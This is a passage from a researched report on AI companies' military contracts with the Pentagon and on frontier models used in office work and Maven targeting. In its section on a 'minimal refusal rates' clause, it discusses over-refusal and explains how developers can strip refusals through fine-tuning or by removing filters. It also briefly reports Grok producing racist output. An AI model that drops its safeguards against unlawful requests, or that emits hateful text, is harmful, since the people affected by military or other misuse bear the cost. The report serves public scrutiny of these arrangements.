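OpenAI's position in late 2026 is the hardest to classify. It is close to Anthropic's if OpenAI's three limits bind the Pentagon, but close to Google's if they only restate existing law.

### Why the companies changed their rules

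The companies most often justify the change by arguing that democracies need better AI than their rivals have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when announcing the Anduril deal that the company "supports U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values", Quartz reported. When employees objected, executives told them that authoritarian states would pursue military AI whatever OpenAI did.

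The developers may well believe this, but it does not explain when they dropped their bans. China was already a rival in 2018, when Google made its pledge, and in 2023, when OpenAI and Meta had their bans. Models did become more useful to armies in between. But OpenAI's first explanation for its change, in January 2024, was about readability, and the argument about democracy became prominent only later that year. OpenAI has since conceded, in its principles for national security partnerships, that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power". It answers that its partnerships should also strengthen the institutions that hold governments to account.

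Revenue is a weaker explanation for dropping the bans than it might seem, because the public sums are small and Meta was giving Llama away. Companies may have hoped to win larger contracts later, or to attract commercial customers reassured by the Pentagon's approval, but there is little public evidence of what they expected to earn.

OpenAI rewrote its policy ten months before the 2024 election, Anthropic made its exceptions five months before it, and Meta announced its own the day before the vote, so a wish to please President Trump cannot explain these first changes. That motive is more plausible for Google, which dropped its pledge about two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. But Google was also the last of the companies to loosen its rules, so it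 may have been catching up with competitors. President Biden had also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, eleven days before Meta's announcement, so any company hoping for favor from either president had reason to loosen its rules.

The order of events in 2024 gives only weak support for the idea that one company's change pushed the next. OpenAI removed its ban before Meta or Anthropic made an exception, so it was not copying them. It may still have thought its policy was out of line with other companies' practice. Google had always allowed cybersecurity work for the military, and Bloomberg reported that Google, Anthropic and Microsoft were helping with the same DARPA cybersecurity competition as OpenAI. Anthropic's exception came five months after OpenAI's change, which is long enough for it to have been a response, but the timing doesn't prove that it was. Meta's announcement and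 Anthropic's agreement with Palantir came within days of each other. Agreements of that size take longer to negotiate, so neither was a reply to the other's announcement, although each company could have known what the other was planning.

Google's history is evidence that a company does not automatically drop its restrictions on military use when competitors sell to the military. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* observes that Google's pledge had set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft. Google kept that pledge for more than six years while both companies sold to the military.

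The evidence of competitive pressure is much stronger for 2026. Albergotti cites one person who said some OpenAI employees wanted ChatGPT on the Pentagon's portal so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage. In a staff meeting after the classified deal, Altman warned that another company, which he suggested could be xAI, might tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* also reports the objection that if every company reasons this way, they will all keep loosening their limits. Google defended its April deal by pointing to the "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies it was joining, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

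Ties to existing contractors probably best explain the changes of 2024. The Pentagon was reportedly trying OpenAI's models through Microsoft before OpenAI allowed military use. When Meta announced its exception, Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own AI tools, though perhaps only for ordinary business tasks. Anthropic made its first exceptions as Amazon was putting Claude on its marketplace for intelligence agencies. In all three cases, a company with long experience selling to the government was already involved, and the developer's rules limited what it could do with the models. This does not explain Google's change, because Google had its own cloud business and did not need another company to reach the Pentagon.

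### Employee protests since 2024

Employees objected to several of these changes, but with much less effect than in 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven and the company gave up the contract.

OpenAI employees argued about the Anduril partnership on the company's internal forums in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that some asked how the company would stop the technology from being used against aircraft carrying people. One accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, while others supported the deal. Management repeated that the work was defensive, and the partnership went ahead.

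Google dropped its pledge two months later and did not restore it. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and union leader, said at the time that employees had long felt the company should stay out of war, according to AlterNet.

The protests grew in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits Anthropic wanted. Others at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter had about 225 signatures at first and later more than 450, mostly from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees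 sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. By March 10 it had nearly 900, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

Altman appeared to agree with the signatories. In Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (February 27, 2026), a source said OpenAI wanted to keep its models in the cloud and off devices such as autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same day. Ninety-six of its employees had signed the joint letter by then, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*, and research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly, "I personally don't think this deal was worth it." Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned.

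This employee protest had some effect, though customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on March 2 OpenAI announced added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

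Google employees tried again on April 27, when more than 600 asked Pichai to reject the classified deal. SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) says the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google could not monitor Gemini on networks cut off from the internet and would have to rely on the Pentagon's word. Google confirmed the deal the next day.

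In its reply, Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations* suggests this statement may have been meant to calm its staff. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the outcome "shameful".

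By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), well short of the 2018 petition. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees once used to organize. Google also had less to fear from agreeing, since OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and Anthropic's experience had shown that refusing could harm a company.

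Secrecy made organizing harder too. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. The researcher worried that such contracts would set a precedent for more capable models and make the terms hard to tighten later, and hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to get management to commit at least to more transparency.

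## The 2025 Pentagon contracts and their terms

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from four agreements signed in the summer of 2025 and from a later lawsuit that forced the government to release some of the paperwork. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. For example, an agent could check the stock of spare parts, detect a shortage, draft an order and send it to an officer for approval. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the agents would serve, as Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

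OpenAI's award was already four weeks old, but CDAO counted it with the other three, so OpenAI did not receive $200 million twice. The four awards look like a single program because their descriptions are almost identical and their agreement numbers are consecutive. OpenAI's June agreement is numbered 0012, and the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists 0013, 0014 and 0015. That notice lists the last company as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and does not mention xAI. CDAO named xAI the same day, so xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase.

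The suppliers described their plans in broad terms. Anthropic mentioned its Claude Gov models and its business version of Claude, and Google advertised cloud services as well as AI. According to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, xAI went further and promised national security customers custom models that would run in classified environments, with help from engineers with security clearances.

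The awards paid the developers themselves to work on military problems. Military staff did not need the awards to use a chatbot. The announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, also describes general access to commercial models through an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage, and models embedded in the department's existing data platforms.

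### How one agreement works

OpenAI's agreement has the fullest public documentation. It is a prototype agreement, for which officials usually describe a problem and invite companies to propose solutions. In an ordinary purchase, the Pentagon writes detailed requirements and companies bid to meet them. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record, lists the agreement as competed but gives no number of bidders, so an outsider cannot tell whether any company was turned down. OpenAI was to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains", which covers nearly everything the department does.

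The two sides then negotiate a price and a list of things to deliver. OpenAI has a "fixed amount" agreement, under which the government normally pays a set sum for each milestone the company reaches, such as a demonstration or a test report. The sum doesn't depend on what the company spent, so the company keeps any savings and covers any overrun. The award notice does not list OpenAI's milestones.

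Officials next have to judge whether the prototype works. A general-purpose model is harder to judge than a truck, which has a required range and load. A model may summarize reports well but plan supply routes badly, so testers need examples from each kind of military work. They also have to repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model.

The Pentagon said little about how it would do this. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, criticized a defense official's answers on the subject, telling DefenseScoop that the official should at least have acknowledged that CDAO would work closely with the four companies to understand how they test their models and search for weaknesses. The question mattered because, a week before xAI announced its award, an update had caused Grok to make racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler",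 as Mathews reported.

After a successful prototype, officials can move a project into production without a second competition, and they can start with one part while the rest is unfinished. But OpenAI's model reached classified networks under the prototype agreement itself, which OpenAI and the Pentagon amended on February 27, 2026, eight months after the award, to allow classified use. A month later, the public record still listed the agreement as a prototype. That label can be misleading because it suggests a laboratory demonstration, while here it also covers software for secret military work.

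### What the government has committed

The recorded value of OpenAI's agreement has barely changed from the roughly $2 million obligated at signing. According to HigherGov, the potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999, when officials extended the end date. HigherGov's figures list the agreement as "100% funded" at $2 million, and the $200 million ceiling appears only in the text of the original announcement.

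HigherGov's entries for the other three companies (*HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase) also show $1,999,998 each obligated as of August 2025. The four obligations total about $8 million, or one percent of the combined ceiling. These records do not show how much of that money the companies had received.

The gap between obligated funds and potential value is unusually wide for the four frontier agreements. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) found that obligated funds under federal AI contracts grew from $261 million to $675 million between its 2022 and 2024 reviews, while the contracts' potential value grew from $355 million to $4.6 billion. By the later review, the government had committed about 15 cents per potential dollar, compared with one cent in the public figures for the four frontier agreements.

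Some spending may be missing from public records. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website. The database that did list them was moving to a site that requires a login. Poulson also drew attention to a separate $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, which is larger than the sum obligated under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* dates the smaller agreement to October 2025 and describes it as "AI platform training", which probably means training for staff.

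Even the full ceiling would be small for most of these companies. Anthropic and the contract records both give a term of two years, so $200 million is $100 million a year. That is one percent of OpenAI's annual revenue rate in June 2025, which was $10 billion according to The Express Tribune (2025). Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's yearly revenue projection had reached $19 billion by March 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

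| Company | Annual revenue | Ceiling per year, as a share | Known obligations per year, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion (June 2025 rate) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Anthropic | $19 billion (March 2026 projection) | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| xAI | No comparable figure | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column spreads the $2 million obligated to each company over the same two years. If the work had ended in July 2026, the estimated completion date in the original notices, the shares would roughly double. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing fast, so newer revenue figures would probably make their shares even smaller.

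xAI is the likeliest exception. It was two years old when it won the award and had far less business than its rivals. If it was earning $1 billion a year, the ceiling would have been worth 10 percent of its revenue, though the sum actually obligated would have been worth only 0.1 percent. For the other three, the agreements could hardly have paid for faster development. A single large training run can cost more than the government had committed to all four companies together.

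The companies were also giving their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing, which suggests they cared more about winning users than about early revenue. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for federal agencies, which can then buy from its catalog without arranging their own terms. xAI's products became available to every federal agency through the catalog on the day of its Pentagon award, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reported. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have the business version of ChatGPT for $1 each. Google offered its Gemini for Government at 47 cents, a price that ran until September 30, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*. That month OpenAI replaced its offer with a free license, which normally costs $15 per user per month, and half-price usage, so agencies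 now pay more as they use the product more, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

### What the released contracts require

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its September 2026 report covers the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

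Much of the joint work is an exchange of information. The Pentagon can give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on current and future models. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis.

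One purpose of the military briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies", which is the clearest sign in the released text that the armed forces might influence what the companies build next. A developer that learns which tasks matter to the Pentagon could train its models to do them better. The contracts also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. But none of the terms that The Intercept quotes sets a deadline for a more capable model or requires a company to train one, so they could affect the direction of development without affecting its speed.

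Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts' mention of autonomous systems undermines the companies' public limits. She said Anthropic and OpenAI had insisted on "firm red lines" against autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to work on autonomous systems for the military. The contract language is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the companies' limits applied to weapons, and an autonomous system can be an unarmed drone or a program that defends a network. Goodfriend has stronger support for her argument that company staff were much more closely involved in the military's AI work than outsiders had understood.

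The companies must also forecast the risks of their own future models. According to the contracts, these forecasts will help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise", and frontier developers have "a clear vision" of the next wave of technology. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that this lets companies judge the dangers of their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have had little supporting evidence and have emphasized risks that serve the companies' interests, including a supposed AI arms race. She wants independent assessments instead.

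Only the developer can describe a model it has not yet released, so the Pentagon would lose useful warnings if it stopped asking developers. But a supplier has an interest in which warnings it gives. If officials ever have to decide whether to order a pause, much of their information about the danger may come from the companies that would have to stop.

### Amendments, redactions and missing documents

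Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating these amendments.

In an amendment dated February 27, 2026, which covers its classified deployment, OpenAI agreed to place engineers inside the military to help government staff set up and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. In its public account of the deal, OpenAI listed these engineers, who hold security clearances, among its safeguards. An engineer who watches officers use the model might notice misuse, but is also there to make the model more useful to them.

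The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI may inspect how the military uses its model, or what happens if it objects. The documents released for Google and xAI have no section of that name. However, the government has yet to release their agreements for classified networks, where such a section would most likely be, so its absence from the released documents does not show that those companies accepted less oversight.

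Those agreements are the largest gap in the public record. The eight deals that the Pentagon announced on May 1, 2026 are just as obscure. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had disclosed "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". The Brennan Center argues more broadly that the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe and effective.

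Redactions also hide more in these agreements than in an ordinary contract, because the two sides wrote their own terms and readers can't infer the missing text from standard contracting rules.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The released files also include an updated contract, numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon requested versions of OpenAI's models that would rarely refuse an instruction, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The contract defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test and refine them for "national security problem sets", which the contract does not describe.

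OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this was the final text. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the department had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it and the department had agreed to remove it. There are some reasons to doubt their denials. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, hours later told The Intercept to disregard that, and days later said it was not the final document. A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, but it does not show which wording.

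Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one. The Pentagon promised to supply the correct document but gave no firm date. The February 27 amendment still has a heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. By both sides' accounts, the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed.

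A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the user asked. After a model has learned to predict text, developers produce refusals mainly by training it further on examples of requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining them. They may also give the model standing instructions, or add separate filters that block certain requests and answers. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, ChatGPT replied that it could not provide "a prioritization scheme".

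A model's refusal rate is the share of test requests it declines. If it declines 60 of 1,000 requests from intelligence work, the rate is 6 percent. A developer can lower the rate by training the model on the same requests paired with full answers, changing its instructions, or removing a filter. These methods adjust a finished model and take far less computing power than training a new one, so a demand for fewer refusals concerns limits on use and has little effect on the pace of development.

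The rate depends on which requests are in the test. Suppose 50 of the 60 refusals were mistakes, with the model declining to summarize lawful reports because they described bombs. A developer could correct those 50 and leave the other ten alone, or it could train the model to comply with everything, which would reduce the rate to zero. The published definition contains no number and no test set, so "minimal" could describe either result.

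Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI has publicly explained why the department wanted the clause, but some practical reasons are easy to see. Military work often involves subjects that consumer chatbots are trained to avoid, such as explosives, hacking and killing. Refusals are also a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because one refusal can stop a whole task. An agent with a 2 percent chance of refusing at each of 20 independent steps would finish about two-thirds of its tasks, while one with a 0.1 percent chance would finish about 98 percent.

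Control is probably also an issue. Even under a contract with Hegseth's "any lawful use" language, a model could refuse some lawful requests, which leaves part of the decision with the developer. P00003 came within weeks of Hegseth's January 2026 order, and the clause would have removed the developer's part in that decision.

A company can make its models refuse less often without giving up its limits. Anthropic's Claude Gov models also refuse less often, yet the company later insisted on its two limits. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, so adapting models for the armed forces seems to have become normal practice.

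Khlaaf fears the broader reading of the clause. She told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". A model that never refuses would help with unlawful requests as well as lawful ones. But refusals offer limited protection. A model usually cannot check who is asking or whether a strike is legal, and an officer's request to sort a list of coordinates may contain nothing that would trigger a refusal. A refusal rule also would not catch an honest mistake about what is at those coordinates.

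Khlaaf also worries about private companies deciding what guardrails a state's military should have. Keeping a model's refusals is therefore unattractive too, because those refusals are based on rules its developer wrote. Congress could write such rules itself, but most of the contracts it would need to examine are still secret or heavily redacted.

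## How frontier models entered daily military use

Officials, contractors and military staff have talked more openly about how they use the models than about the contracts. They do office work on GenAI.mil, an unclassified web portal, and intelligence and targeting work on classified networks, mainly in Palantir's Maven Smart System. The same families of models run in both places, but errors can be more serious in Maven, which helps officers decide what to bomb, than on the portal, where a bad answer may only mean a mistake in a travel form.

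### GenAI.mil and office work

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its staff in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported. OpenAI had accepted the portal's terms in February, more than six months before ChatGPT launched there. That is slow for a department whose strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release.

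The Pentagon has cleared all three models for sensitive information that is not secret. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, handles documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can upload files and set up custom versions for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the department "the world's largest bureaucracy" in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). She said much of its work is printing briefing papers, filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. Most of that work probably doesn't need the most capable model available.

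According to a Pentagon press release that DefenseScoop quoted, over 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months and wrote "tens of millions of prompts". If the total was 50 million, the average user sent about eight prompts a month. Either most people tried the portal and rarely went back, or a small group sent most of the prompts. Some use is compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff who had not run a product through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office", a rule meant partly to make them learn.

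Another official warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". This official pays for Claude at home and estimated that it takes 20 minutes there to do work that takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to specific limits. GenAI.mil had no API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, and the official could not build agents or use the portal's models inside an email inbox.

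The complaint about agents is odd, because the press release advertised "hundreds of thousands of agents", and in July 2026 the portal's staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The two sides may be using the word differently, since "agent" can mean either a saved set of instructions for answering one kind of question or a program that reads incoming mail, looks things up and sends replies. The official seems to have wanted the second kind. These limits come from how the military has connected the models to its other software, so a more capable model would not remove them.

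The Pentagon also wants its programmers to use AI. Under an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, they must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used. Programmers may not paste the department's non-public code into unapproved AI tools, including private subscriptions.

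### What a language model does inside Maven

Maven Smart System is a map-based program that combines intelligence from many sources and lets officers plan and order strikes from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts check the labels. An officer can then select a target, see which aircraft or weapons could reach it, compare them by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch the result.

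Much of this works without a language model. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell, using roughly 20 people where the cell had more than 2,000. Claude reached classified networks only in late 2024, so it cannot have produced that gain.

The language model mainly adds a way to question the system in ordinary English. Palantir's documents describe tools for analyzing uploaded files, building assistants that know a unit's own information, and checking whether the rules allow staff to share a piece of intelligence with an ally. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections.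 An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Sources disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not recommend targets directly. Kahn told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. But Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

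These accounts may describe the same thing. For example, an officer might ask for every missile battery near a port, ranked by importance. The language model would turn the request into a search of batteries that other software had already found, perhaps weeks earlier, and write up the answer. The officer would still receive a ranked list and would probably look most closely at the top entries.

Military targeting has several stages at which people are supposed to catch mistakes. Defense One sets them out, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

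1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of each strike would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write orders for the units that will carry it out.

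Maven shortens at least some of these stages. According to Defense One, department policy requires a human to select every target. Directive 3000.09 does not require this for all autonomous weapons, so Defense One is probably describing how the military runs Maven.

A human decision can still be very quick. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He offered this as evidence that targeting is a process and that AI does not pick the targets. But four hours allows only about 14 seconds per strike. Other people presumably review the plan afterward, and how much time they get matters more than whether a human formally approves. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the think tank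 Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality" if people trust the machine.

The military is building more of its work around Maven. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to estimate roughly 80,000 users by May 2026. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. The fiscal 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. That is almost three times the combined ceiling of the four frontier AI awards of 2025, though the figure does not show how much, if any, would go to the companies that train language models.

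### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. Defense One cites reports of a much bigger claim, that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools. An officer could have used Claude to summarize incoming messages without using it to plan the mission. The public evidence supports little more than the claim that Claude was in use at the time.

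The evidence for Iran is better because officials spoke on the record. The United States and Israel began their attack on February 28, 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds, without naming any products. The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role in choosing and striking targets. The White House said US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

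Stanley also gave what is probably the firmest official evidence about Claude. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), he said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. This confirms that the military used Claude in the war, but not what it used Claude for.

The public has to rely on press reports for that. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS gives almost the same number for the targets that Maven as a whole helped to strike in the first 24 hours, so The Decoder may have credited Claude with the work of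 the entire system.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". But he thought the military had kept to the principle that a human makes the final decision.

Amodei was answering a question about the worst known mistake of the war. On the war's first day, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, many of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighboring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence records still showed it as part of the base. Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment while it investigated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

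Accounts conflict on why the school was struck. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be at fault. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought the site had probably come from a list the military had compiled over decades. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, investigators found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not exchange the information.

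The accounts agree that the records were out of date, and a language model that searches outdated records will fluently repeat their errors. Defense One argues that Maven made targeting faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but Defense One infers it from the mistake, and the explanation is weaker if the site had been on a list for years.

The public may never learn what AI contributed in Iran. Asked about a US strike in 2024, a military spokesperson said the armed forces could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths. If the military kept similar records in Iran, its own investigators could also have trouble finding out.

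### More companies on classified networks

For more than a year, Claude was the only frontier model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI agreed to supply its own in February 2026, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced a much larger group of companies. The first press release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Oracle joined a few hours later, so some reports count seven companies and others eight.

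Only some of the eight are frontier developers. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, supply their own leading models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly for the computing services that models run on. Officials also wanted open models, whose files a customer can copy and run without the developer's help. A supplier of such a model that falls out with the Pentagon can stop providing improvements, but it cannot take back the copy already on military machines.

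The agreements cover networks for secret and top secret information and allow "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcements gave no dates for the models' availability and did not mention payment. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full security authorization. The announcement therefore shows which suppliers the Pentagon wanted, but not how many new models its analysts could use that day.

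Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He later gave a reason unrelated to the dispute: the department's only model might have fallen behind its competitors. Kahn called the expansion "long overdue". She thought comparing several models would teach staff that each makes different mistakes, but that staff also needed training in when not to trust the models.

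### Replacing Claude

Fortune (2026) reported that after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, Trump gave the armed forces six months to phase out Claude, which was already part of many military platforms. Contractors also had to remove it from their Pentagon work.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine estimated that this would take minutes. The military then has to redo much of what it built around the old model, which is harder.

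A new model must pass strict security reviews before it runs on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Michael, quoted by CSIS, said he could not just turn on a few other models because classified systems have elaborate protections and connecting software to them takes a lot of work.

Staff also have to rewrite their prompts, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. For example, a tool might prompt Claude to list every vehicle mentioned in a report, one per line, so that another program can map them. A replacement model might add an opening sentence or write "two trucks" on a single line, which would make the map wrong. Engineers can find such faults only by testing the new model in each tool on examples with known answers.

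Operators need retraining too. Those who spent months with Claude learned which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The most skilled users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate routines around Claude.

Some staff resisted giving up Claude. In March, several people who worked for or with the military said they considered it better than the alternatives, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Some were delaying the change, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One IT contractor said career technology staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers.

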